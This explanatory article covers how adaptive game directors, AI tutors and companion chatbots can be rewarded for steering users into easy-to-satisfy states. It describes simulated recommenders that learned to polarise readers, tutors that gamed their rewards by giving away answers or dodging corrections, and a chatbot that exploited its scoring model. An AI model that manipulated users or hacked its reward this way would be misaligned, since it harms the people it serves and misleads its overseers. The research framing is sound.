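# AI game masters, tutors and companions that shape the people whose responses train them

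## How these systems guide people and learn from their responses

Some games, tutoring programs and companion chatbots adapt to the people who use them. Such a system chooses what a person encounters next (an enemy, an exercise, a reply), records what the person does, and may use that record to choose differently later. Meanwhile, people gain skill, form habits, get bored and come to like what they see often, and the system causes some of these changes.

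A very simple AI tutor might have only two options after each answer, to praise the student or to set a hard exercise. Its makers want to know how much algebra the student learns, but they cannot measure that minute by minute, so they score the tutor on whether the student is still in the app ten minutes later. Praise rarely drives students away. Hard exercises teach more, but some students close the app when they get one. The tutor could earn the same high score by teaching so well that students want to stay or by getting them used to praise.

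The example is invented, but real developers face the same tension. In *How Duolingo’s AI Learns What You Need to Learn*, published in IEEE Spectrum in early 2023, three researchers who helped build the system that picks exercises for the language-learning app write that students often get frustrated and quit when material is too hard, while easy material might keep them engaged without challenging them as much. *MC-CPO* (Olukola and Rahimi, 2026), a paper on safer training for AI tutors, includes a penalty meant to stop a tutor from falling back on encouragement and hints, which can produce engagement (measured use, such as session length or days active) while asking little of the student.

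### The feedback loop

In a feedback loop, a system acts on a person, records the response and uses it to change how it acts. Duolingo's system, Birdbrain, is a convenient example because its builders have explained each of the loop's four steps.

1. The system estimates the person. Its *user model* is an estimate of the *user state*, which means whatever about a person affects their responses and can change: skill, mood, habits, preferences. The first version of Birdbrain kept a single number for each learner's ability. From that number and the difficulty of an exercise, it predicted how likely the learner was to answer correctly.
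2. The system acts. The rule by which it chooses an action from what it knows of the person is its *policy*. The invented tutor might praise after every wrong answer and set something hard after two right ones. Duolingo's software uses Birdbrain's predictions to select exercises for the next lesson.
3. The system records the response. Gaps at this step can mislead everything after it. Birdbrain's first version received results only when a learner finished a lesson, and learners abandon roughly 20% of the lessons they start. It therefore had no data on the moments when people gave up, and its builders suspected that many of those people had just hit something too hard. The second version receives results during the lesson.
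4. The system updates. A wrong answer lowers Birdbrain's estimate of the learner's ability and raises its estimate of the exercise's difficulty. The first version updated once a night. The second, to which Duolingo switched entirely in May 2022, updates its picture of the learner within minutes.

The loop also needs a *reward*, the number that developers train a system to make as large as possible. For the invented tutor, it is 1 if the student is still there after ten minutes and 0 if not. This reward is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for something harder to measure, in this case learning. Deployed tutors typically rely on proxies too. Olukola and Rahimi list task completion, correct answers and session length, and explain that developers cannot easily measure real learning as it happens.

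*Reinforcement learning* is a family of methods for learning a policy from rewards. The system tries actions, observes the reward that follows each one, and shifts towards the actions that brought more reward. It can do this without an explanation of why an action worked. For example, students may stay after praise because it gives them the confidence to go on, or because they have stopped expecting anything harder, and the tutor records a 1 in both cases.

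Proxies can fail even when the student does not change. *ClinTutor-R1* (2025), which describes a tutor for medical students, reports that in early trials a reward for reaching the right diagnosis taught the tutor to give the diagnosis away, and that a reward for friendliness could make it soften or avoid corrections of dangerous mistakes. These are ways to earn the reward without teaching well. The tutor that accustoms students to praise also changes the people whose responses determine its reward.

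### Game directors, tutors and companions

Products differ a good deal in what they observe, what they can change and what counts as success.

A *game director* is software that adjusts a game's difficulty, pace or opponents during play. A well-known example is the AI Director in Valve's Left 4 Dead, a cooperative game in which four players fight through crowds of zombies. Booth's *The AI Systems of Left 4 Dead* describes how the Director estimates each player's "emotional intensity". The estimate rises when zombies injure the player or when a zombie dies nearby, and it decays once no zombie is engaging the player. The Director sends enemies at full strength until intensity passes a peak threshold, continues for another three to five seconds, and lets the current fight play out. It then holds back most threats for 30 to 45 seconds, or until the team has moved far enough ahead, before building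 up again.

Booth's slides describe no reward that the Director tries to increase. They list replayability as one of Valve's design goals, on the grounds that it promotes long-term engagement and that a growing community brings continuing sales.

A *game master* narrates a game's story and guides players through it. People have long done this job in tabletop games, and language models can now do it in text. A game master observes what the players say and choose, and can change almost anything in the plot.

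Tutors usually work with narrower material and a longer record of each learner. Duolingo tracks which exercises a learner gets right, what time of day they tend to practise and which reminders have worked before. It can change the next exercises and the wording of the reminders. Its researchers tested Birdbrain against the company's older rules and reported in IEEE Spectrum that learners spent more time on tasks in the app and advanced faster to harder material. Speed through a course is a better proxy for learning than time spent, but still an imperfect one, since a learner can reach the later units without being able to hold a conversation.

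Duolingo as a company also has a goal for daily-user growth. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Duolingo Q3 2026* (2026), the company set aside $11.4 million in the third quarter for a company-wide bonus that depends on that goal. Its chief executive credits recent growth to a strategy that puts teaching quality and user growth first. These may well go together, but the bonus goal measures only user growth.

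Companion apps such as Chai offer conversation for its own sake, often with a character that the user picks or designs. Chai observes the user's messages and whether the user carries on, and it can choose which of several candidate replies the user sees. In 2023 its developers described choosing replies with a model trained on users' behaviour, and they judged the results by how long conversations lasted and how many users came back. Of the three products, Chai has the fewest measures of success other than engagement. A language course has a syllabus and tests that a learner can fail, but there is no agreed test of good company, so it is easier to treat a long conversation as a sign that the product works.

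### How many people use them

AI companions are common among young people. In a Gallup survey of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*). *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (Crossmap News, 2026) reports a similar result from a survey by Young Life, a Christian youth organisation. More than a third of the adolescents and young adults surveyed in 11 countries said they had an AI companion, and most of those said it was easier to open up to than certain friends or family members.

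These surveys count people and give little information about how much each person talks. Companionship looks much smaller when measured by message volume, at least on general-purpose chatbots. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9% of messages, against 28.8% for practical guidance. The two kinds of figure are compatible because someone who confided in a chatbot twice last year counts fully in a survey but adds very little to a message log. A ChatGPT log also leaves out the apps that people download specifically for company.

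Duolingo gives an idea of how many people use AI tutors. It had 64.9 million daily users in the third quarter of 2026, up 29% in a year, according to 24/7 Wall St. That figure doesn't include people who use other companies' tutors or ask a general chatbot to explain their homework.

### Fixed rules and retraining

At the fourth step of the loop, a system can update its estimate of the person, or it can update its policy. Popular accounts tend to treat these two quite different kinds of learning as one.

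The AI Director adapts to players during a match but never retrains on their responses. It revises its intensity estimates throughout, but Valve's designers chose the thresholds and timings, and the algorithm in Booth's slides has no step that changes them. Many older mathematics tutors also adapt within a session without retraining. They keep setting problems on one concept until the student shows mastery, then move on.

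People can complete the feedback loop by hand. *A General Multi-method Approach to Design-Loop Adaptivity in Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (Huang, Aleven and colleagues, 2020) uses the term "design-loop adaptivity" for redesigning a tutor using data from its students. A company does something similar when it tries two versions of a product on different groups of users and keeps the one that performs better. Even if the software doesn't learn, a few years of such tests will gradually change the product to improve whatever the company measures.

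Retraining automates this. *Learning to Prompt* (Chang, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) describes a live test with 359 Dutch high-school students in March and April of that year. The tutor was a language model, and a smaller model, the router, chose which of 20 sets of teaching instructions the tutor should follow. One set might call for step-by-step hints, another for having the student explain the idea back. Students often skipped the exercises that would have shown what they had learned, so the researchers had another language model grade each conversation on 14 yes-or-no features, such as whether the student showed understanding, and used the grade as the router's reward. The router chose the set it rated highest four times out of five. Otherwise it drew one at random, weighted by its ratings, to keep gathering varied data. The researchers added each day's conversations to the router's training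 data.

This router revised its rule over time, but it chose based on the school subject and topic, with no estimate of the individual student. The AI Director does model the person, but its rule stays fixed. A system that both modeled the person and revised its rule could learn which treatment produces high scores from which kind of person, and that combination raises the most concern here.

A fixed rule can still affect people badly in a way its designers chose or overlooked, but someone can find the problem by reading the rule. A policy that retrains on people's responses can learn to influence them in a way that nobody on the team thought of.

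### Adapting to a person and changing a person

A system adapts when it changes to fit the person. When Birdbrain lowers its estimate of a learner and picks easier sentences, it changes only the lesson. A system changes a person when it changes their user state. *Steering* is any action that changes a person's choices or user state, whether or not this is good for them. A tutor that never steered would be useless, since students come to it to change.

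What a system offers people affects the responses it learns from. In *The Personalization Paradox*, Ontañón and Zhu (2021) give the example of a film service that wrongly concludes that a viewer likes only science fiction. It then offers only science fiction, the viewer watches some because nothing else is offered, and the viewing record seems to confirm the mistake. Alternatively, the model is right at first, but the viewer tires of being offered only science fiction and wants documentaries.

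For their own project, the researchers built an app to get people walking more. It showed each user other users' step counts and learned whether that user responded better to people who walked more or to people who walked less. Competitive features would probably have got people moving, but they would also have pushed users to compare themselves with more active people, which would have spoiled the estimate of what each user preferred. The researchers left those features out, and concede that the app may have motivated people less as a result.

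People's preferences can change more easily than they suspect. In *The problem of behaviour and preference manipulation in AI systems*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) cite a 2012 study by Hall, Johansson and Strandberg in which experimenters secretly altered participants' answers. Participants often shifted their views to match the altered answers. A system that reports people's tastes back to them could change those tastes in the same way, even if no one designed it to.

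An *easy-to-satisfy state* is a user state in which a person gives high reward for little of what the system is meant to provide. For example, two groups of 100 students use the invented tutor for a month. The tutor mostly praises the first group, and 97 of those students now stay on a typical evening as long as the praise continues, though only 50 would stay for a hard exercise. It mostly sets hard exercises for the second group, and 85 of those students stay for them. The tutor scores higher with the first group, 97 to 85, even though the second group has learned far more algebra.

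Whether training leads to the first group depends on details such as how far ahead the system counts reward, but it can happen even when the engineering is careful. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that common ways of training systems on human preferences can reward the systems for influencing those preferences.

The score alone will not show which of these has happened. Ashton and Franklin argue more generally that once a system has shaped its users for a while, nobody can tell whether it serves them very well or has changed them so that its service looks good. A tutor's makers could at least set an algebra test, but the makers of a game or a companion must first decide what to test. The question for all three kinds of system is what, if anything, stops a system from making people easier to satisfy instead of serving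 them better.

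## Why learning from responses can reward changing the person

Engineers usually model a system that learns from rewards as a *decision process*, which has states, actions, the chance that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for every step. For a chess program, the state is the position on the board. For a tutor or a companion app, the state has to include the person, because the same reply can please one user and bore another.

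*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* formalizes this. In its model, a state consists of the outside situation and the user state, which the paper calls the person's "cognitive state". An action can change either part, and in the simplest version the person judges each step by the preferences they have at that step. When training maximizes total reward, preferences are like any other part of the environment, so the best policy shifts them if that brings more reward later.

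### A worked example

Suppose a user starts out demanding. On each turn, the system can serve them for a reward of 0.5 or steer them for a reward of 0.4. Steering might mean flattering the user or lowering their expectations. Each attempt to steer has a 0.2 chance of making the user permanently easy to satisfy, after which every turn earns 0.9.

Which policy is better depends on the *horizon*, meaning how far ahead the system counts reward. A discount factor g, between 0 and 1, often sets it. Reward on the next turn counts g times as much as reward now, reward on the turn after that g² times as much, and so on. At g = 0, only the current turn matters. At g = 0.9, the horizon is roughly ten turns.

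Serving on every turn is worth 0.5 + 0.5g + 0.5g² + …, which adds up to 0.5/(1 − g).

Call the value of steering V. The current turn brings 0.4. On the next turn there is a 0.2 chance that the user is easy to satisfy, which is worth 0.9/(1 − g), and a 0.8 chance that nothing has changed, which is worth V again. So:

V = 0.4 + g × [0.2 × 0.9/(1 − g) + 0.8 × V]

Solving for V gives (0.4 + 0.18g/(1 − g)) / (1 − 0.8g).

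| Discount factor g | Value of serving | Value of steering |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 0.9 | 5.0 | 7.2 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 87.6 |

Steering is the better choice once g exceeds 5/9, or about 0.56. An attempt loses 0.1 now and has a 0.2 chance of adding 0.4 to every later turn, so on average it adds 0.08 to each. Later turns have a combined weight of g/(1 − g), so the attempt breaks even when 0.08g/(1 − g) equals 0.1.

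This is a very short horizon. In a conversation of four turns that all count equally, steering throughout yields an average reward of about 2.12, while serving yields 2.

These numbers are invented, and changing them moves the threshold. If steering worked only 2% of the time, it would be worthwhile only above about g = 0.93. The result also depends heavily on how long changes in people last. If easy users had a 50% chance of becoming demanding again on each turn, the threshold would be about 0.77, and if that chance were 80% or more, steering would never be worthwhile.

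*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* proves a result for cases where a person has two possible states and the system can move them from one to the other, with certainty and permanently. If the system can earn more reward per turn after the switch than it ever could before, then with a long enough horizon every optimal policy makes the switch. Over enough turns, the extra reward outweighs even a large one-off loss from switching. In the paper's example, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories. The system loses 100 points the first time it shows him one, but this makes him a conspiracy theorist, and each later one earns 100. A system that plans three or more turns ahead will convert him.

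### Incentives that a short-sighted learner misses

Setting g to 0 can fail to solve the problem, even though a system that counts only the current turn gains nothing from an easier user later. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed how in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. *Auto-induced distributional shift* is their term for a change in an algorithm's inputs that the algorithm itself causes. For example, a news recommender scored on predicting clicks can improve its score by predicting better or by making its audience easier to predict. Such shifts can also be good, as when a collision warning system changes the data on collisions by preventing some of them.

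In their terms, an incentive is *present* when a behaviour would raise the score. It is *revealed* to a learner that would pick up the behaviour given unlimited training, and *hidden* from one that wouldn't. A learner *pursues* the incentive when it behaves that way, which it may fail to do by chance or because it has too little data. In the worked example, the incentive to steer is present in any long conversation, and setting g to 0 is supposed to hide it.

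The researchers built two tiny environments to test whether incentives stay hidden. In one, an agent either cooperates or defects on each turn. Cooperating costs it 0.5 now and brings it 1 on the next turn. They trained the agent on current reward only, so it should always defect. "Cooperate" sounds like the good option, but here it means giving up reward now to set up a better-paying situation, as steering does in the worked example. (The other environment has the same trade-off in a prediction task: a deliberately bad guess about one number makes another number easier to predict later.)

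Ordinary learners almost always passed the test. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and, at set intervals, replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. Agents now often cooperated, especially in large populations with short intervals. Some learners cooperated by chance, received the benefit a turn later, and had high scores when copying took place, although no individual learner had started to count future reward. The outer loop, which selects among learners, therefore rewarded cooperation even though the inner loop, which trains each learner, did not.

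The effect also appeared when the method compared learners after every turn, so a longer view wasn't the whole explanation. Krueger and colleagues suggest that an agent that usually cooperates has probably just cooperated, so its current reward tends to be high and cooperation looks better than it is. They found the same error in a simple learner with no outer loop and a discount factor of 0. It ended up mostly cooperating in 10 of 30 runs, though only from a starting point they chose to make this possible.

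Companies often have an outer loop of their own. A developer might train a chatbot on the next reply alone, then keep whichever version has the most users returning after 30 days. In the worked example, a version that steers averages 0.4 on the first turn, matches the serving version at 0.5 on the second, and reaches 0.83 by the tenth. A company comparing the two on the first turn would pick the version that serves, but on the tenth it would pick the one that steers. It can select a steering version that nobody designed, as long as the candidates differ slightly by accident and it measures late enough.

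### Three routes to a higher score

A system can raise its score by changing people, by losing the ones who are hard to please, or by exploiting people's mistakes without changing their tastes.

Krueger and colleagues simulated a news service with ten types of reader and ten types of article. When a reader saw an article, readers of that type became more interested in similar articles, and they visited more or less often depending on how much they liked what they saw. A small neural network learned to predict which article each visitor would click. When the researchers added population-based training, predictions became accurate sooner, and the readership and its interests both changed faster. After a few hundred steps, the readership had typically narrowed to a single type.

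The simulation has both kinds of change built in, so it can't measure how much real readers change, but it is useful for comparing recommenders. Above 60% accuracy, recommenders that had gone through selection had shifted their readers more than equally accurate ones that hadn't, but below 60% they had shifted them less. This suggests that a recommender has to be fairly accurate before selection can push it towards changing its audience.

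Losing people can raise a score even if nobody changes. Suppose 60 of 100 users are demanding and give a score of 0.5 per turn, while the other 40 are easy to satisfy and give 0.9. The average is 0.66. If 50 of the demanding users leave, the average rises to 0.82. The total falls from 66 to 41, so losing them helps the system only if the company scores it by its average, or if new users replace the ones who left.

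Averages can hide losses in real products too. Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, describe a change at Pinterest, an image-sharing service, that ranked images lower if people were likely to open and abandon them within a second. Overall figures for the home feed improved, but longer measurement showed engagement and return visits worsening among users outside the core group, and the team gave those users a separate threshold. There is no sign that the system gained from these users returning less often.

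The best account of exploiting a mistake is an economics paper, *A Model of Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2023). It models a platform that offers a user one product at a time, at a price the platform sets. The journal version is *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (2025).

Each product in the model is either good, and never produces bad news, or bad, and eventually does. Some bad products are "glossy", meaning that something such as their looks or a delayed cost hides their flaws for a while. The longer the user goes without bad news, the more confident they become that the product is good, and the platform raises the price to match. Suppose an ordinary bad product takes a month on average to produce bad news, and gloss lasts a year on average. The user then takes about 13 months to discover that a glossy product is bad, and pays more and more in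 the meantime.

Without data on other customers, the platform offers whichever product the user thinks best until bad news about it arrives, then moves to the next. With such data, it can tell which products started out glossy and are therefore certainly bad. If gloss fades quickly, the platform earns more by steering the user away from glossy products, and both sides gain. If gloss lasts, the platform earns more by offering them, and the user ends up worse off than before the platform had the data. A wider range of products then harms the user further, at least when the user has little idea which ones are good, because the platform has more chances to find a glossy one.

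The user in this model knows that gloss exists and draws the right conclusions from their own experience. Their one mistake is to overlook that the platform's choice of what to offer also carries information. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that a fully rational user could treat any offer other than the product they rate highest as a sign of manipulation, and the platform then couldn't use its data.

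By the same reasoning, tutors should worry us more than games. A player usually notices within an evening that a game has become dull, but a language exercise that teaches little can feel productive for years, until the learner tries to hold a conversation.

### A simulated recommender that polarised its users

The news service in Krueger and colleagues' simulation changed its readers a little with each recommendation. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) tested whether a system would learn a plan with distinct stages, including one that loses reward.

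*User tampering* is when a recommender increases engagement by influencing people's opinions or preferences. One test for this compares a trained system with a hypothetical copy that is trained the same way, but in a world where recommendations have no effect on later preferences. The test counts the real system as exploiting user tampering if it would ever recommend something different from the copy. This requires no assumption about what the system or its designers intended.

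Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulated recommender made 30 recommendations to each of five users, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and was rewarded for clicks. The "strong left" user, for example, started with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking either of the others. Showing users articles from the opposing side made them more likely to click articles from their own side, up to a limit of 75%. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule loosely on research finding that seeing opposing views on social media can increase polarisation.

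They used Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of the long-run reward from each action in each state. With left-wing users, the trained policy went through three stages:

1. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it mostly showed left-wing and centrist articles, and the responses revealed which kind of user it had.
2. For the second quarter, it mostly showed right-wing articles, which these users rarely clicked. This made the users more left-wing.
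3. For the second half, it mostly showed left-wing articles and collected the extra clicks.

The system did the reverse with right-wing users. It showed mostly centrist articles to the centrist, whom the rule didn't affect. The same pattern appeared with users who were not part of its training.

A much cruder policy did about as well. It recommended at random for the first ten turns and then stuck to whichever source had earned the most clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because training repeatedly settled on the polarising policy even though a less manipulative one earned similar reward. The result is also somewhat encouraging, since a developer who ruled out tampering might lose little. But the comparison isn't clean, because the crude policy's ten random recommendations include three or four from the opposing side, so it also polarises people a bit by accident.

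The simulation shows that a standard algorithm can find a staged plan when one exists and the problem is small enough to search. It is much weaker evidence about whether real people can be influenced this way, because Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote the polarisation rule themselves.

### Are real systems too short-sighted to find these strategies?

There are good reasons to doubt that deployed systems plan like this. *Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to support wellbeing, describes current training as aimed at the next turn. Developers rarely measure longer-term outcomes and struggle to turn them into frequent training signals. *Dialogue Model Optimization via Agent Game and Adaptive Tree-based GRPO* (2026) makes the same criticism of the reinforcement learning methods commonly used for dialogue.

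Even developers who want a long horizon have trouble getting one. Wang and colleagues explain that return visits are rare, come late and are hard to trace to any particular recommendation. Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) describe this problem in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, which covers their work on Ash, Slingshot AI's mental-health chatbot. They trained a model to predict how users would behave after each possible reply, including whether they would come back on later days. Its predictions of return hardly differed between candidate replies. In simulation, picking replies by predicted return alone therefore raised retention (the share of users who come back) only about half as much as picking them by a mix of 26 signals.

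Exploration is another obstacle. Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender had only three possible actions and could try each one many times, whereas a chatbot can send an enormous number of different replies. If steering worked only once in 1,000 attempts, the system in the worked example would have to give up reward about 1,000 times, on average, before it first saw how much reward an easy user gives.

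The obstacles above count against elaborate plans like the polarising one, but they don't rule out steering that is rewarded immediately. In the worked example, if an attempt to steer earned 0.55 instead of 0.4, the system would choose it even at g = 0. A reply such as "You're right" can please a user immediately, so a system doesn't need a long horizon to learn it. *Position* argues that training on the next turn already reinforces agreement and validation in this way.

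Optimizing over a longer horizon sometimes helps. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* gives the example of clickbait, which gets a service more clicks now but loses its users' trust later. A recommender will choose clickbait if it optimizes only one step ahead, but will avoid it if it optimizes further ahead. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. No horizon length is safe, though, because a short one leaves out the later losses from steering people, and a long one gives the system time to gain from steering them.

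Developers are also finding ways to make up for the shortage of long-term data. Wang and colleagues searched Pinterest's records for behaviour within a session that predicts whether users will return later, such as saving images or exploring related ones in depth. They then rewarded the recommender when users behaved this way. In live tests, one of these rewards raised the number of weekly users by about 0.1%, which is small but valuable at Pinterest's size. The recommender doesn't need to plan weeks ahead, because the behaviour it is rewarded for is a proxy for what happens weeks later.

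A system can try out new behaviour on simulated users without annoying anyone. *Dialogue Model Optimization via Agent Game and Adaptive Tree-based GRPO* trains a dialogue agent against a simulated user to sustain long conversations. Training on longer conversations doesn't by itself make the reward harder to game. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) reports that a chatbot trained over several turns with a simulated patient still exploited its scoring model, using some of the same tricks as in single-turn training, such as asking several questions in one reply.

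In simulations from Zhu and colleagues' work on Ash, choosing replies only for how likely the user was to agree achieved 95% of the gain in predicted retention that the 26-signal mix did. The simulated users also wrote shorter messages and expressed less distress, which the researchers attributed to people opening up less rather than feeling better. The mix with the highest predicted retention penalised long messages from users. The team rejected it in favour of the 26-signal mix, which left distress roughly unchanged.

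They then trained a chatbot on that mix and compared it with the existing one for three weeks, with about 6,700 real users in each group. The share of users who returned after a day was 2.15 percentage points higher with the new chatbot, and the share who returned after a week was 2.60 points higher. Its users also expressed more insight and positive emotion, and agreed with the chatbot more. The researchers did not measure depression symptoms in this test, so it is unclear how much of the increase in returning users came from people getting better.

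## How a system estimates a person's skill and state, and why the estimates go wrong

A system needs to estimate user state to tell whether its users are getting better or only easier to please. It can't observe skill or mood directly, so it infers them from answers, match results or messages. The estimate can be badly wrong even when it predicts the person's behaviour well.

### Bayesian knowledge tracing

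Bayesian knowledge tracing estimates whether a student has mastered a skill from their right and wrong answers. It dates from the 1990s, and Pradhan, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *StanBKT*, describe it as still one of the most widely used student models. The standard version assumes that a student either has a skill, such as adding fractions, or lacks it. It uses four numbers:

- the *prior*, the chance that the student already has the skill
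- the *slip* rate, the chance that a student who has the skill answers wrongly
- the *guess* rate, the chance that a student who lacks the skill answers correctly
- the *learning* rate, the chance that a student who lacks the skill picks it up during an exercise

Suppose the prior is 0.4, the slip rate 0.1 and the guess rate 0.2. Of 100 such students, 40 have the skill, and 36 of those answer correctly. The other 60 lack it, and 12 of those guess correctly. That makes 48 correct answers, 36 of them from students with the skill, so a correct answer raises the estimate to 36/48:

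0.4 × 0.9 / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.75

A wrong answer would lower it to 4/52, or about 0.08.

The model then adjusts the estimate to account for learning during the exercise. With a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate rises from 0.75 to 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.775, which becomes the prior for the next exercise. The model makes this adjustment after every exercise, even if the student learned nothing.

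Developers usually fit the four numbers to past students' answers, and several sets of numbers can fit equally well. In the example, 48% of students get the first exercise right. The same would happen if only 20% of them had the skill and the guess rate were 0.375, but the estimate after a correct answer would then be 0.375 instead of 0.75. Later answers can help distinguish the two explanations, though Pradhan and colleagues note that the ambiguity is a well-known problem with the method.

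### Skill ratings

Games usually need a scale of ability, because players keep improving and the system has to compare them with each other. Many use some version of the Elo rating, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess. Girard, Vie and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Human Learning using Reinforcement Learning*, apply the same kind of update to students:

new estimate = old estimate + K × (result − prediction)

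The result is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The prediction is the chance of a correct answer, which depends on the gap between the student's ability and the exercise's difficulty. If the two are equal, the prediction is 0.5, and with K = 0.4 a correct answer raises the ability estimate by 0.2. If the prediction is 0.9, a correct answer raises the estimate by only 0.04, while a wrong one lowers it by 0.36. In a two-player game, the opponent's rating replaces the difficulty.

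Call of Duty, a series of online shooting games, rates players' skill in a more complicated way. According to Activision's *The Role of Skill in Matchmaking* (2024), the company scores each player's performance after a match and compares it with everyone else's, including teammates'. The less likely the outcome was, the more the player's rating changes.

K determines how quickly a rating responds to new results. Activision points out that about 3% of players will lose five even matches in a row by chance. With K = 0.4, the formula would estimate such a player's chance of beating an equal opponent at 31%, when it is really 50%. With K = 0.1 the estimate would be 44%, but a player who had really got worse would spend longer facing opponents who were too strong. Activision says stability and rapid correction largely conflict, and it tunes the balance between them for each game mode.

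### What a language model infers from conversation

A chatbot can estimate things about a person even if no one designed a user model. Developers first train a language model to predict how texts continue, and clues about the writer improve these predictions. For example, a message full of technical terms probably continues differently from a beginner's. During a conversation, the model receives the earlier messages as input, so clues about age, mood or expertise can influence each reply even though there is no stored rating to look up.

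Developers can also make the estimate explicit by having a model read a conversation, write a note such as "beginner, anxious about the exam", and add that note to later conversations. The Dutch tutoring trial described earlier took a similar approach, using a language model to grade whether students had shown understanding.

What people say can be weak evidence of their state. Suppose half of the students who understand a proof say "that makes sense", and so do 40% of those who don't. If a student had a 50% chance of understanding it, the remark should raise the estimate only to about 56%. Knowledge tracing uses slip and guess rates to allow for this kind of error, but a written note may just record that the student understands. Users of companion apps also often play characters, so someone who writes as a heartbroken knight may be cheerful.

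Silence is also ambiguous, since a user who says less about their problems may be feeling better or may be holding back. When the simulated users of Ash, the mental-health chatbot, seemed to open up less, a system that took their messages at face value would have recorded an improvement.

### Students who exploit hints

Students *game the system* when they get through exercises by exploiting how the software works instead of thinking about the material. They may guess rapidly until they get the right answer, or keep asking for help until the tutor gives them the solution. *Why Students Engage in Gaming the System Behavior in Interactive Learning Environments* reports that 10 to 40% of students do this at least some of the time, depending on the tutor.

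Tutoring software often makes it easy for students to get answers without working them out. *Student Log-Data from a Randomized Evaluation of Educational Technology* (2018) describes Cognitive Tutor Algebra, which moves students on once its model judges that they have mastered a skill, even though the last hint for a problem shows the complete solution.

Suppose hints let the students in the first example who lack the skill answer correctly 90% of the time. Then 54 of the 60 students without the skill answer correctly, along with 36 of the 40 who have it. Only 36 of the 90 correct answers come from students with the skill, so the right estimate after a correct answer is still 0.4. A system that assumes a guess rate of 0.2 records 0.75, and about 0.94 after a second correct answer.

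A system that wrongly credits a student with a skill will still seem to predict the student's answers well. It predicts that a student with the skill will be right 90% of the time, and a student who lacks the skill but uses hints is also right 90% of the time. While the hints are available, further answers won't reveal the mistake.

The error can be larger with other settings. *BEAGLE* (2026), which simulates students learning to program, takes a prior of 0.10, a learning rate of 0.25, a slip rate of 0.05 and a guess rate of 0.20 from earlier work, and counts a skill as mastered once the estimate reaches 0.7. Two correct answers raise the estimate from 0.10 to 0.87. If both came from hints that lead to a correct answer 90% of the time, and the student learned nothing from them, the estimate should be 0.11.

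Hints also teach, so a tutor that counts every answer after a hint as wrong can underestimate what a student has learned. Pradhan and colleagues cite a 2008 study of a reading tutor in which help increased both learning and guessing. Some versions of knowledge tracing therefore treat help as a separate factor, or let the guess rate depend on the circumstances. Even a hint that gives away the full answer can be useful as a worked example. *Student Log-Data from a Randomized Evaluation of Educational Technology* cites a 2012 finding that asking for either of the first two hints on a problem had a negative effect on average, while asking for the final one had a positive effect.

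*Off-Task Behavior in the Cognitive Tutor Classroom* (Baker, Corbett and colleagues, 2004) is the classic evidence that students who game a tutor tend to learn less. In the classrooms studied, gaming was much more strongly linked to reduced learning than any other off-task behaviour was. How often a student gamed the tutor correlated with their final test score as strongly as their prior knowledge did. This doesn't prove that gaming caused the low scores, since students who were already lost had more reason to do it.

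The design of the software also accounts for much of the problem. *Understanding Gaming the System by Analyzing Self-Regulated Learning in Think-Aloud Protocols* (Zhang, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which software features, such as abstract hints and poorly designed toolbars, explained up to 56% of the variation in gaming, more than five times as much as student traits such as interest in mathematics. In the paper's own experiment, ten university students talked aloud while using a chemistry tutor. While gaming, they often said more and were more likely to notice errors, but they planned less. This suggests that gaming isn't idleness, though ten students are too few to be sure.

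A developer's choice of reward could encourage students to overuse hints. *Data-Driven Hints in Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (2026) reports that hints giving the exact next step improve completion rates, but can also lead students to request them rapidly without engaging with the material. A tutor trained to increase completions or recorded mastery might therefore learn to give such hints freely. Students who came to depend on them would be easy to satisfy, and the tutor would score highly while teaching them very little.

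In *Measuring the Impact of Student Gaming Behaviors on Learner Modeling* (2025), Liu, Li and colleagues added simulated attempts to game the system to real records from two mathematics tutors. They trained three kinds of student model on the altered records and tested them on unaltered ones. Rapid random errors reduced a standard measure of predictive accuracy by 15.2% on average, while hint abuse, which they could simulate for only one of the tutors, reduced it by 1.83%. The second figure measures only how well a model predicts answers. Hint abuse could still distort estimates of mastery, an effect the researchers left to future work.

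### Players who lose on purpose

Students who abuse hints look more skilled than they are. In competitive games, some players want to look less skilled, because a lower rating brings easier opponents. Activision calls this *reverse boosting* and explains how it affects the choice of a performance metric.

The obvious metric of skill is kills divided by deaths, but players can lower it by killing their own characters. Someone with 10 kills and 5 deaths has a ratio of 2, which falls to 0.5 if they add 15 self-inflicted deaths. Activision's next candidate counts only deaths caused by enemies, so the ratio stays at 2 regardless of self-inflicted deaths. But it doesn't account for time, so a player who gets 10 kills and one death in the last minute scores the same as one who took the whole match.

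Activision says it keeps revising its metrics and doesn't publish the final formula. Excluding self-inflicted deaths can't fully prevent players from losing on purpose, since they can still stand in the open and wait for an enemy, though that takes time and is dull. Matchmaking data could show whether a player's results collapse for a few games and then recover once opponents get easier, but a tired player who takes a week off might produce much the same pattern.

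### How the system distorts its own record

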